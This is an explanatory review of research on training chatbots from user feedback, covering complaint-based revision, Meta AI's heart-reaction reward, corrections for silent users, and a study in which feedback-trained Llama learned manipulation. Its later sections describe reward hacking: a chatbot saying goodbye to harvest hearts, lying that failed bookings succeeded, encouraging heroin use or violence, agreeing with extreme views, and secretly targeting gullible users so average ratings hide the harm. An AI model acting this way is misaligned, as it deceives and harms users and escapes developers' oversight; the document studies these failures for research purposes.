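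The results on real complaints are much weaker. The annotators' agreement with the automatic check was only 0.24, based on 63 examples. The check also measured whether the revision followed the user's request, and only one of the two revisions was written with access to that request. The rise from 70% to 89% therefore shows that Gemini can follow an instruction, but not necessarily that the answer improved.

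Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only the more useful complaints, using Gemini 3 Flash to remove any that reflected one user's taste, such as the request for a vegan recipe. The model kept 47.9% of the complaints, and annotators agreed with 86% of its decisions in a sample of 165. Liu and colleagues did not filter complaints this way, which partly explains why the two studies disagree.

Another problem is that the judge never saw the complaint. If a user asks for a shorter answer only afterwards, a judge who sees just the original question may reasonably prefer the longer one. Liu and colleagues had already measured this effect by using a reward model to compare answers revised after a complaint with answers written from scratch. Without the complaint, the reward model preferred the revised answer only 19% of the time on LMSYS and 9% on WildChat, compared with 48% and 44% when the complaint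 was included.

This supports Don-Yehiya and colleagues' claim that the evaluation can hide the benefit of feedback. But even a scorer that was told what the user wanted did not prefer the revised answers overall. The judge's failure to notice fixes also doesn't easily explain the WildBench losses. Those questions were new to the models and had no complaints attached, so GPT-4 had no requested fixes to overlook, although it could still have favoured a more polished style.

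### From revising one answer to training a model

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the feedback only to revise answers. They expect their findings to hold for training but did not test this. The difference matters because a model revising an answer can read the complaint, while a trained model has to do better on new requests before anyone complains. For example, "Make it vegan" is excellent feedback for revising one user's recipe, but training on it could wrongly change how the model answers everyone.

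*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two uses. It split each piece of feedback into individual points and used the model being trained to classify them. A point was a fix if every good answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, and a preference if a good answer could do without it. The rest, such as unrelated requests and vague remarks, were unusable because they gave the model nothing reliable to learn. In real feedback from WildChat, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points as fixes, 43% as preferences and 38% as unusable.

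The share of fixes is well below the 47.9% that Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept, though the two studies used different tests and counted different things. By either measure, more than half of real feedback is unsuitable for changing a model's default behaviour.

Experiments on simulated feedback probably overstate the quality of the feedback a developer would get from chat logs. Li and colleagues used a stronger Qwen model to check whether the feedback on each task was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. The feedback met all three conditions in 97% of tasks with simulated users but only 50% with real users.

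### Training methods that use complaints

Jin and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite its answers after users complained, then trained it to prefer each rewrite to the original. They also gave it a summary of each user's tastes from their earlier conversations. This could reduce the vegan recipe problem, because the model can associate the preference with a particular user instead of applying it to everyone.

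OpenAI's o3 compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones on WildChat conversations, taking the user's history into account. The untrained Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons. Training it on rewrites made without the user's complaint raised this to 46.3%, and training it on rewrites that used the complaint raised it to 52.0%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction following, using the complaint raised the score only from 34.7% to 35.2%. Using the complaints thus helped mainly when the judge took the user's history into account.

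Ten people also compared answers and preferred the trained model's to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time. They did not compare the trained model with the one trained on rewrites made without complaints, so their votes don't show how much the complaints contributed.

Jin and colleagues' gains depended heavily on using reward models to filter out poor prompts and any rewrite that scored below the original answer. Without the filter, training improved results on WildChat conversations by 2.5 points instead of 23.4. This fits Liu and colleagues' description of the raw signal as noisy. Jin and colleagues had also replaced ChatGPT's logged answers with ones from Llama, so the complaints matched the answers less well than they would in a live product.

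Another method, *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses complaints mainly to identify responses the model should avoid. The model then generates new responses to serve as preferred examples, and the process is repeated as the model improves. After two rounds on about 11,000 complaints, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7. The model was normally given the complaint when generating new responses, but leaving it out made little difference.

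Wang and colleagues also tested SPIN, a method that treats responses users liked as the preferred examples. The same Qwen model's score fell from 48.7 to 37.9. SPIN did even worse on a dataset rated by GPT-4, so the drop seems to come from the method itself rather than from using praise. The liked responses also came from older ChatGPT models, which Qwen may already have surpassed. For the same reason, some of DRIFT's benefit may come from steering Qwen away from an older model's habits. Repeating DRIFT's training with old responses that nobody had complained about would show how much the complaints matter.

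*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that uses the complaint directly and does not need a program to detect it first. The model processes its own response twice, once as it originally appeared and once with the user's next message added to the prompt as a hint. For each word or word fragment in the response, training uses

log(probability with the hint / probability without it).

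If the hint lowers the probability of a word from 0.2 to 0.05, the word's value is log(0.25), or about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely. In one example, the user asked for a more formal draft email, and words such as "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative values. When the next message was unrelated, such as a multiplication problem, the values were close to zero.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for feedback, and then separately on 14,000 chosen at random:

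| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |

The improvements are modest, but they show that training on unfiltered logs need not damage a model much. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 points on difficult prompts. By contrast, training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged responses lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

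This method does not distinguish between a fix and a preference, so a request for a formal email can make the model's other emails more formal. The researchers acknowledge that it also cannot distinguish well-meaning users from those trying to make the model misbehave. Li and colleagues modified the method so that only fixes change the model's default behaviour, while a second component determines when an optional preference applies. With simulated feedback, the original method barely changed Qwen3-8B's average score (49.2 to 49.6), while the modified one raised it to 55.9. With real feedback, the modified method raised the 14-billion-parameter Ministral model's AlpacaEval score by about 2.5 points. Applying preferences to everyone reduced that gain by 1.7 points, and discarding them reduced it slightly more.

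A developer can also avoid the problem by keeping each user's feedback separate. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) does this without training the model, using activation steering, the method that made sentiment labels more consistent between dialects. The steering direction is the average difference, over a user's conversations, between the model's activations during its first answer and during its answer after feedback. Steering therefore shifts new answers towards what the user usually requests.

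Wang and colleagues tested this method on 40 simulated users, with another language model judging which answers each user would prefer. The best version raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, from 1364 to 1605, which corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons. However, much of the gain may not come from personalization. In a test on five of the users, adjustments taken from a user's own conversations scored only 32 to 72 points higher than adjustments taken from other people's. The rest of the gain could come from changes that most of the simulated users wanted. Wang and colleagues also warn that some users prefer flattery or unjustified confidence, and that a method that learns what a user wants will learn these preferences too.

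## Heart reactions as a reward at Meta AI

Learning from written complaints requires a program to find and interpret them, and many of the errors in the WildChat and LMSYS studies arose at that step. Heart reactions can be used without such a program. In 2025, Meta trained versions of its chatbot, Meta AI, to earn more hearts and gave these versions to real users. Han and colleagues could therefore report how users reacted to a model trained on users' reactions, which the BlenderBot study could not do.

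### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of Meta AI can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They checked the last of these by testing whether new users' first-day reactions predicted whether they would be active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how many prompts the users had sent and how often they had generated images.

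A ten-point rise in the percentage of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that a new user would stay. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If half of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds would mean about 52% stay.

This effect is small for a very large change, since only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart. Meta's most successful version raised that rate to 0.128%. If the percentages in the retention analysis are shares of messages, that increase corresponds to only about 0.02% higher odds of users staying.

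The link between hearts and return visits may not be causal either. People who already like the chatbot are presumably more likely both to give hearts and to come back, so earning more hearts might not make users more likely to return.

Hearts also come from a narrow range of conversations, mainly companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Users often give one to end a conversation warmly. Hearts are probably a poor measure of how well the chatbot explains a tax form.

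### Training a model to predict hearts

Han and colleagues built a dataset of one million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's response, and a label of 1 if the response got a heart or 0 if not. A random million messages would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so the team added enough hearted messages to make up 10% of the data. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to estimate the probability of a heart. This heart model served as the reward model.

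They tested the model on 5,000 later conversations. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the hearted one higher 85% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising which conversations tend to get hearts, not from judging the responses. Someone thanking the chatbot for its company is more likely to give a heart than someone asking for a train time, almost regardless of the reply. Recognising this difference doesn't help a reward model rank different responses to the same prompt, which is what it has to do.

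Han and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to do this from unrelated conversations. From a public dataset of paired responses, one preferred and one rejected, they removed one response from each pair. A model trained on the remaining responses ranked pairs only 3% less accurately than one trained on complete pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. This is encouraging, but every response in that experiment had a correct label, whereas the only label for most of Meta's responses was the absence of a heart.

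### What the heart model's accuracy shows

The main evidence for the heart model's reliability comes from ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had already tested on users. Han and colleagues had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the heart model's scores. They compared these averages with the changes in the rate of heart reactions in the A/B tests and found a linear correlation of 0.95. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that would reduce heart reactions, alongside checks for helpfulness, factuality and safety.

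The correlation shows that the model predicts hearts, but not that hearts measure quality. Suppose the ten versions differed only in how cheerful they were, and users gave more hearts to the more cheerful ones. The correlation could then be nearly perfect even if all ten gave the same wrong answers. Han and colleagues found that the heart model was poor at telling factual from non-factual responses, and expected it to help only with tone or style. Better training might not fix this, because users who do not know the right answer can give a heart to a wrong one.

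The correlation seems to have held up under training on hearts, although none of the ten versions had been trained that way. The heart model's average score rose by 18% in one version that Meta later trained on hearts and by 33% in another, while the live heart rates rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions fall within the margins of error of the live results, but the comparison is rough because the heart model was trained on data with far more hearts than usual. The model still predicted hearts reasonably well even as the chatbot's behavior worsened. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, heavy training raised the reward model's score while the quantity it was supposed to predict fell.

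### The live test

Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rewards: the heart model's score, a helpfulness score based on annotators' preferences, and a safety score. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four responses to a prompt, the relevant reward model picked the best, and the chatbot trained on that one. A KL penalty limited drift from the original model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts varied:

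| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts, so the increases amount to roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts. The smaller increase has a p-value of 0.034, but this calculation treats prompts as independent. Meta assigned users to versions, and one user can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is larger. The 28% increase is much less likely to be due to chance.

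The helpfulness score fell by about 4% at a weight of 0.1 and 16% at a weight of 0.3. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. Meta trained the helpfulness model with a Bradley–Terry loss, under which a score difference of d means that annotators should prefer the higher-scoring response with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If the gap is the same on every prompt and Meta did not rescale the scores, annotators should prefer the version without the heart reward about 56% of the time at the higher weight, where the score dropped by 0.25 points, and about 52% of the time at the lower weight, where it dropped by 0.07. Users would probably not notice the smaller loss, but the larger one is a substantial loss to accept for a friendlier tone.

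Tone was the most visible change. Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where they were already common.

### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

The chatbot also began to end conversations for no reason. In one example, a user greeted it partway through a conversation, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time.

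The chatbot's habit of saying goodbye began in the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The word itself probably had little to do with this, since users tend to say goodbye when they have finished, and a heart on the last message may be a rating of the whole conversation. But the label was attached only to that message, so the heart model learned to give farewells high scores. This gave farewells an advantage whenever they appeared among the chatbot's four candidate responses, and training on the selected responses made them more common. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the version trained without them.

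Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking at a weight of 0.3 but not at 0.1, where they saw no repetitive goodbyes. But the share of messages containing "bye" had already nearly tripled at 0.1, which was more than half of the total rise. A developer who looked only for repetitive goodbyes would have missed most of the change.

Saying "bye" more often cannot explain most of the additional hearts. At the higher weight, an extra 2.1% of messages contained the word. If each of them gained a 0.1% chance of a heart, as the training data suggests, the overall heart rate would rise by only about 2%, not 28%. Removing the farewells would therefore lose Meta few hearts and leave the main cause of the increase, probably the warmer tone, in place. Whether that tone is a real improvement or a subtler form of reward hacking depends on whether it helps users, which heart counts cannot show.

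Meta's team for social chat later had the same trouble with thumbs-up reactions. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and compared the result to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. They also found three other biases:

- Users rarely rewarded a clarifying question but did reward the final answer, so the reward model preferred long answers to questions.
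- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could score well by recognising the activity.
- The model gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed before the response.

They concluded that these biases made models of user reactions unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Balancing hearts against other rewards

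The heart model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Han and colleagues tried removing unsafe examples from the training data with a lightweight safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias, possibly because removing hearts given to harmful answers does not add any to refusals. They kept the adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

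It may not have compensated fully. Safety violations rose from 11.4% to 12.8% at the lower heart weight, but no further at the higher one. Han and colleagues observed that hearts generally aligned with helpfulness but conflicted with safety.

They also suggest, but did not test, a different way to combine the rewards. A developer could require a response to be helpful enough before hearts count at all, instead of giving hearts a fixed weight. Suppose one candidate response is a sudden goodbye with a heart score of 0.06 and a helpfulness score of 0.2, while another answers the question with scores of 0.04 and 1.5. The goodbye would win if only hearts counted, but requiring a helpfulness score of at least 1 would exclude it, so the answer would win.

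This should work well against pointless farewells, which a helpfulness model can easily score low. Meta seems to have compared responses to the heart prompts on hearts alone, so even a simple threshold would have been a new constraint. It would do less against flattery, because helpfulness models can have the same biases as users. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, publicly available reward models often scored agreeing with a false belief higher than correcting it.

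Another option is to reward many user behaviours at once. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, using Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. They trained a model to predict 39 behaviours, such as agreeing, complaining, reporting an insight and returning within a few days. They then used different combinations of the predictions to choose among candidate responses in conversations with simulated users.

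Selecting for more agreement and less disagreement raised the rate of agreement by 7.3 percentage points and reduced signs of distress by 1.8 points, but users also wrote 2.9 fewer words per message. Zhu and colleagues conclude that users were disclosing less rather than feeling better. Selecting for longer user messages instead encouraged users to dwell on their distress.

A weighted combination of 26 signals avoided both problems. It was the only combination that increased appreciation and positive emotion without significantly changing distress or negative emotion. It also raised the predicted chance of users returning by more than twice as much as selecting directly for that prediction did. The prediction barely differed between candidate responses, since a single message seldom determines whether someone comes back next week.

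Zhu and colleagues then trained a chatbot to prefer responses that scored higher on this combination of signals, and it improved user retention in a live A/B test. But when they used the combination as the reward in online reinforcement learning, responses grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content, and simulated users disengaged more often. Balancing many signals removed the failures that came from relying on one, but not those that appear only when a model is optimised heavily for the combined score.

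### Users who never react

Han and colleagues labelled every response without a heart as 0, including those that users liked. If 80% of users were satisfied, about 720,000 of the 900,000 examples without a heart would have come from satisfied users.

Like other random errors, these mistakes slow training but don't change the ranking of responses if satisfied users are equally likely to give any response a heart. If that probability is θ and dissatisfied users never give hearts, a response that satisfies users with probability p has an expected reward of pθ, so ranking by expected reward is the same as ranking by p.

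The ranking goes wrong when θ varies. Suppose the chatbot sends 100,000 farewells and 100,000 factual answers:

| | Farewells | Factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 60% | 80% |
| Satisfied users who give a heart (θ) | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Hearts | 300 | 80 |
| Heart rate | 0.30% | 0.08% |

The factual answers satisfy more users, but the farewells get almost four times as many hearts. A model that predicts hearts perfectly would score the farewells higher.

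### Weighting by the chance of reacting

Recommender systems have a similar problem, because people cannot click on a film or song they were never shown. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by weighting each click by 1/θ, where θ is the chance that the user saw the item. For hearts, θ is the chance that a satisfied user reacts.

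In the example, each heart on a farewell counts as 1/0.005 = 200 satisfied users, and each heart on a factual answer as 1/0.001 = 1,000. The 300 hearts on farewells then represent 60,000 satisfied users, and the 80 hearts on factual answers represent 80,000. Dividing by 100,000 gives the correct rates of 60% and 80%.

Training a reward model also requires negative examples, and counting every message without a heart as a dislike would include the satisfied users twice. Saito and colleagues therefore give each positive reaction a second, negative weight of 1 − 1/θ as an example of dislike. For factual answers, this weight is −999. The 99,920 messages without a heart count as one dislike each, and the 80 hearts subtract 79,920, which leaves the correct number of dissatisfied users, 20,000.

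The method is unbiased because the expected heart rate is pθ, and dividing by θ leaves p. This requires the right value of θ. If the developer uses an estimate θ̂ instead, the method gives

estimated satisfaction = p × θ / θ̂.

If the developer believes that 0.2% of satisfied users give hearts to factual answers, but the true rate is 0.1%, estimated satisfaction falls from 80% to 40%, and farewells again look better. Any estimate above about 0.133% reverses the ranking. The difference between 0.1% and 0.133% is about three hearts per 10,000 satisfied users, so the developer has to measure a rare event very precisely. Underestimating θ makes estimated satisfaction too high, and an estimate of 0.05% would imply that 160% of users were satisfied.

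Even with the right θ, the satisfaction estimate can be very noisy. The number of hearts on factual answers would typically vary by about nine from one batch of 100,000 messages to the next, and each heart counts as 1,000 users. The estimate's standard error is therefore about 9 percentage points, compared with about 0.13 points if every user gave a rating.

Saito and colleagues reduce this noise by clipping, or setting a minimum for θ, so that no single reaction gets an enormous weight. A minimum of 0.2% would halve the standard error for factual answers, to about 4.5 points, but it would also lower the estimate to 40%, which is the same error as before. In their tests with simulated clicks on films, weighting beat the uncorrected method at every level of bias, but by less when the bias was severe.

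### How ImplicitRM estimates who would have reacted

Developers do not normally know θ. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method that tries to learn θ together with user satisfaction. The paper's main example is users copying a response, but the reasoning also applies to hearts.

ImplicitRM assumes that every user who reacts to a response liked it. It also assumes that, for a given prompt and response, a user's tendency to react is unrelated to whether they liked the response. One small network on top of a frozen language model estimates p, the probability that the user liked the response, and another estimates t, the probability that the user is someone who would react. A heart requires both, so its probability is pt.

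When there is a heart, the user liked the response. When there is none, ImplicitRM divides the example between three explanations. Suppose that the current estimates are p = 0.8 and t = 0.1, so that 92% of responses get no heart:

| Explanation for no heart | Probability before observing the result | Share of the 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it, but doesn't react | p(1 − t) = 0.72 | 78% |
| Disliked it, and would have reacted to a good response | (1 − p)t = 0.02 | 2% |
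| Disliked it, and doesn't react anyway | (1 − p)(1 − t) = 0.18 | 20% |

The response therefore counts as 78% liked and 22% disliked, whereas Meta's method would count it as entirely disliked. ImplicitRM trains both networks on these divided labels, uses the new estimates to divide the examples again, and repeats the process.

If the estimates are right, the labels are also right on average. Hearts contribute pt, and messages without a heart contribute their probability, 1 − pt, times the share that users liked:

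pt + (1 − pt) × p(1 − t)/(1 − pt) = pt + p(1 − t) = p.

In the example, this is 0.08 + 0.72 = 0.8.

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets whose responses already had quality or safety ratings. They converted the ratings to good or bad, hid some of the good labels to imitate users who do not react, and measured how well each method recovered the true labels. In this table, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average:

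| Dataset | No reaction counted as dislike | Best existing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The best existing methods of correcting for missing reactions scored nearly as well as ImplicitRM, so most of the gain over the uncorrected method came from correcting for them at all. Basic weighting by the chance of reacting did poorly, scoring 0.06 on HelpSteer, below the uncorrected method. Wang and colleagues attribute its poor results to treating missing reactions as dislikes, which Saito and colleagues' version avoids.

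They also used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to be safer. On WildGuardMix, a set of harmful requests, its safety score was 77% with the uncorrected reward model, 84% with the best alternative and 88% with ImplicitRM. The labels rated the severity of harm, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work with hearts, which users may not give to a refusal even when refusing is right.

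The simulation was also easier than Meta's problem. The chance of a reaction depended on whether the response was good, and the researchers then hid positive reactions at random, so two good responses had the same chance of getting a reaction, whatever their topic or tone. The results support the method's treatment of satisfied users who stay silent, but the simulation did not test the method on farewells that attract far more hearts than equally good answers. Reactions were also much more common than at Meta. The lowest rate tested was one reaction per ten good responses. If 80% of Meta AI's responses satisfy users, its rate is about one heart per 800 good responses.

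### Why hearts alone cannot reveal the chance of reacting

The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimates of p and t are already correct, but heart data determine only the product pt. A developer would see a heart rate of 0.08% if 80% of users were satisfied and 0.1% of them reacted, or if 20% were satisfied and 0.4% of them reacted. ImplicitRM's update cannot distinguish between these cases, because the sum above returns whatever p it started with, as long as pt matches the heart rate. The estimates then depend on the networks' starting values and on what patterns the networks can represent.

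*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes the general problem. A model can fit the data perfectly by assuming that every satisfied user reacts, which would mean that only 0.08% of users are satisfied. To rule out such answers, a developer needs more information. It would be enough to know that θ depends only on certain features, such as the topic, and that every topic has some recognisable kind of response that satisfies everyone. The heart rate on those responses would then equal θ for that topic. A correct unit conversion might satisfy everyone, but it is hard to think of a reply to a lonely user that would.

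Having both thumbs-up and thumbs-down does not solve the problem. In the example at the start of this reference, 1,000 users gave eight thumbs-up and eight thumbs-down. This fits 80% satisfaction if satisfied users react at a rate of 1% and dissatisfied users at 4%, but it also fits 50% satisfaction if both groups react at 1.6%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* measured how much outside information helps, using simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions on UltraFeedback. The raw average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on how strong the bias was. Statistical models without good information about reaction rates still missed by 22 to 33 points, while a model given approximate rates missed by 4 to 13.

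Bekker and Davis mention a more direct remedy, which is to label a small random sample. Meta could ask randomly chosen users whether a response satisfied them, though users who ignored the question would introduce another selection bias. If 80% of users said they were satisfied with factual answers and 0.08% gave hearts, θ would be 0.1%.

That survey would correct the comparison between farewells and factual answers, but not necessarily between two factual answers. Suppose a warm answer and a dry answer each satisfy 80% of users, but the share of satisfied users who leave a heart is 0.15% for the warm answer and 0.05% for the dry one. If the developer applies the average θ of 0.1% to both, estimated satisfaction is 120% for the warm answer and 40% for the dry one. Training would still favour the warm tone unless the survey was large enough to measure θ separately for each style.

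Weighting can also remove real differences in how much users liked a response. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, uses a similar correction, along with one for mistaken feedback, on the grounds that people react mostly to responses they feel strongly about. If delighted users give more hearts than merely satisfied ones, some of the variation in θ reflects how much they liked the response. A method that sorts users only into satisfied and dissatisfied would treat that variation as bias and remove it.

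## Training on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users

Even if Meta had known exactly how satisfied each user was, training on that information could still have produced a worse chatbot, because people are sometimes pleased with answers that mislead or harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested how far this can go. Language models played the users and rated every conversation, so there were no silent users to account for and no moods to infer from text, which isolates the effect of approval itself.

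### How the experiment worked

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for it to respond to. Another copy of Llama played the user and, in that role, rated the replies from 1 to 10. In one of the four settings, GPT-4o-mini did this instead because Llama wasn't realistic enough.

In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of conversations. The researchers gave a thumbs-up to the 1/16 of conversations with the highest ratings and a thumbs-down to the 1/16 with the lowest, then trained the chatbot on both groups with KTO. They chose KTO because it needs only good or bad labels, which real users provide when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rather than pairs of answers to the same prompt. They repeated the process with the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising.

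The labels were much less noisy than real users' ratings, with almost no errors about what the simulated users liked, because the conversations those users liked best always got a thumbs-up.

### What the chatbot learned in each setting

At first, all the simulated users were what Williams and colleagues call gameable, meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. Ratings rose in all four settings:

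| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do | Mean rating before | Mean rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Encourage drug use, theft or violence | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking help | Hide failed bookings | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice on a risky act | Play down the dangers | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Political questions | Agree with any view, however extreme | 6.8 | 9.6 |

In the therapy setting, simulated users wanted permission to do something they knew was bad for them. After training, the chatbot told one of them, a chef who had survived an overdose, that taking a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. In the political setting, a user asked whether change sometimes requires violence, and the chatbot said it does and praised Stalin's results.

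Some simulated users asked for advice on a risky act they were undecided about. One was considering skipping a dose of the medicine that keeps the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. A program estimated how likely each user was to go ahead after reading the chatbot's reply. The simulation gave users who went ahead a good experience, which made them rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot therefore got higher ratings by persuading users to take the risk.

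The mechanism is clearest in the booking setting. A user asks for a table at a rooftop restaurant, and the chatbot sends the request to a booking tool. The tool returns an error and an instruction not to give false information. The user can't see the request or the error. If the chatbot admits that the booking failed, the user tends to give a low rating. If it says the table is booked, the user is delighted. No table is booked in either case, so p is 0 for both replies in the formula for expected reward, but a is much higher for the lie. The customers in *Learning through Discernment* made the same mistake when they thanked an agent for work it hadn't done.

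Besides lying, the chatbot learned other ways to avoid a low rating. It would carry on as if nothing had happened, for example by asking for more details, or suggest that the user might not want the booking after all.

Some of these habits spread to settings the chatbot hadn't trained in. The version trained to give advice on risky acts scored 7.7 on bookings, up from 2.9, and consistently lied about them. The version trained on therapy talk scored 9.6 on political questions, as high as the version trained on politics. But training on bookings did not raise ratings in therapy talk.

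The problem also appeared with other models and another training method. Three of Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, became more harmful. Llama did too when the researchers trained it to imitate only the best-rated conversations instead of using KTO.

### When only 2% of users reward harmful replies

Everyone is gameable in the booking setting because nobody can see the error, but in therapy talk many people would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement they know is bad for them. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, in which as few as 2% were gameable and the rest approved of sound advice. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, like the notes that some chatbots keep about past conversations. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent.

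The chatbot learned to encourage harm when the profile suggested a gameable user and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers illustrate this with two versions of a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. Both have the same history and send the same message, but one is independent and the other is gullible. The chatbot offered to help the independent one explore the causes of his anger, but it told the gullible one to shout more and said his wife should be more submissive.

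The average rating gives no hint of this. The last row of this table weights the two groups by their share of users:

| Users | Share | Mean rating before | Mean rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameable | 2% | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Others | 98% | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| All | 100% | 6.7 | 7.1 |

A developer would see average satisfaction rise by 0.4 points. Gameable users account for only about 0.04 of that (2% of 2.2), so the average would look almost the same if the chatbot had never learned to target them. Reporting the groups separately would not reveal the harm either, because ratings rose most among the users the chatbot was harming. An A/B test based on ratings would favour the new version in both groups.

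Someone has to judge the replies, not just the ratings, to notice the harm, and harmful replies are rare. Even if every reply to a gameable user were harmful, a reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of finding no harmful replies. Reviewing conversations with a thumbs-down would help little, because these users were pleased.

### How easily a model can recognise gameable users

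A profile that calls someone gullible is an unusually clear clue. Williams and colleagues also tested several other clues, with half of the users gameable. In one test, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, with red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and it did so faster than with users described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained chatbot more careful at first. The colour result means a developer can't prevent targeting just by removing sensitive traits from the profiles.

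The chatbot made more mistakes when it had weaker clues about which users were gameable. In two tests without profiles, the users' first messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the chatbot had to tell users apart by how they responded. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

The ratings give a rough idea of how clear a clue has to be. The chatbot that trained only on gameable users got 8.6 from them but 1.4 from other users in therapy talk. The original chatbot got 4.3 and 6.8. If q is the probability that a user is gameable, encouraging harm raises the expected rating when

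8.6q + 1.4(1 − q) > 4.3q + 6.8(1 − q),

which requires q to be above about 56%. If 2% of all users are gameable, a clue has to be about 60 times as common among them as among everyone else to raise q that far. The profiles in the main experiment easily met this standard. The subtle messages probably did not, so a chatbot relying on them would have had little reason to target so small a minority. This is only an approximation, because the training used the highest and lowest ratings instead of the average.

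The calculation suggests that the risk grows as a chatbot learns more about its users. Ratings from paid annotators are safer in this respect because the model usually knows nothing about the person rating it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Memory and personalisation remove this protection by giving the model information about individual users.

### Adding safety data

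One common precaution is to keep training the model on examples of safe behaviour. In every round, Williams and colleagues mixed in examples from HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets in which people had compared answers for safety or helpfulness. They labelled the preferred answers good and the others bad. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, the chatbot was about as harmful in therapy conversations as without them.

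This is less surprising given what the chatbot had learned from the mixed population. Most of the safety examples concern ordinary requests, and a model can answer those safely while still encouraging a user who wants permission to relapse. The added data includes nothing that offsets the thumbs-up the harmful reply received.

### Filtering with an LLM judge

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a plain question about harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale, where they removed anything scoring above 2. In a fourth version, the chatbot trained on the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version eliminated it or was best across the four settings.

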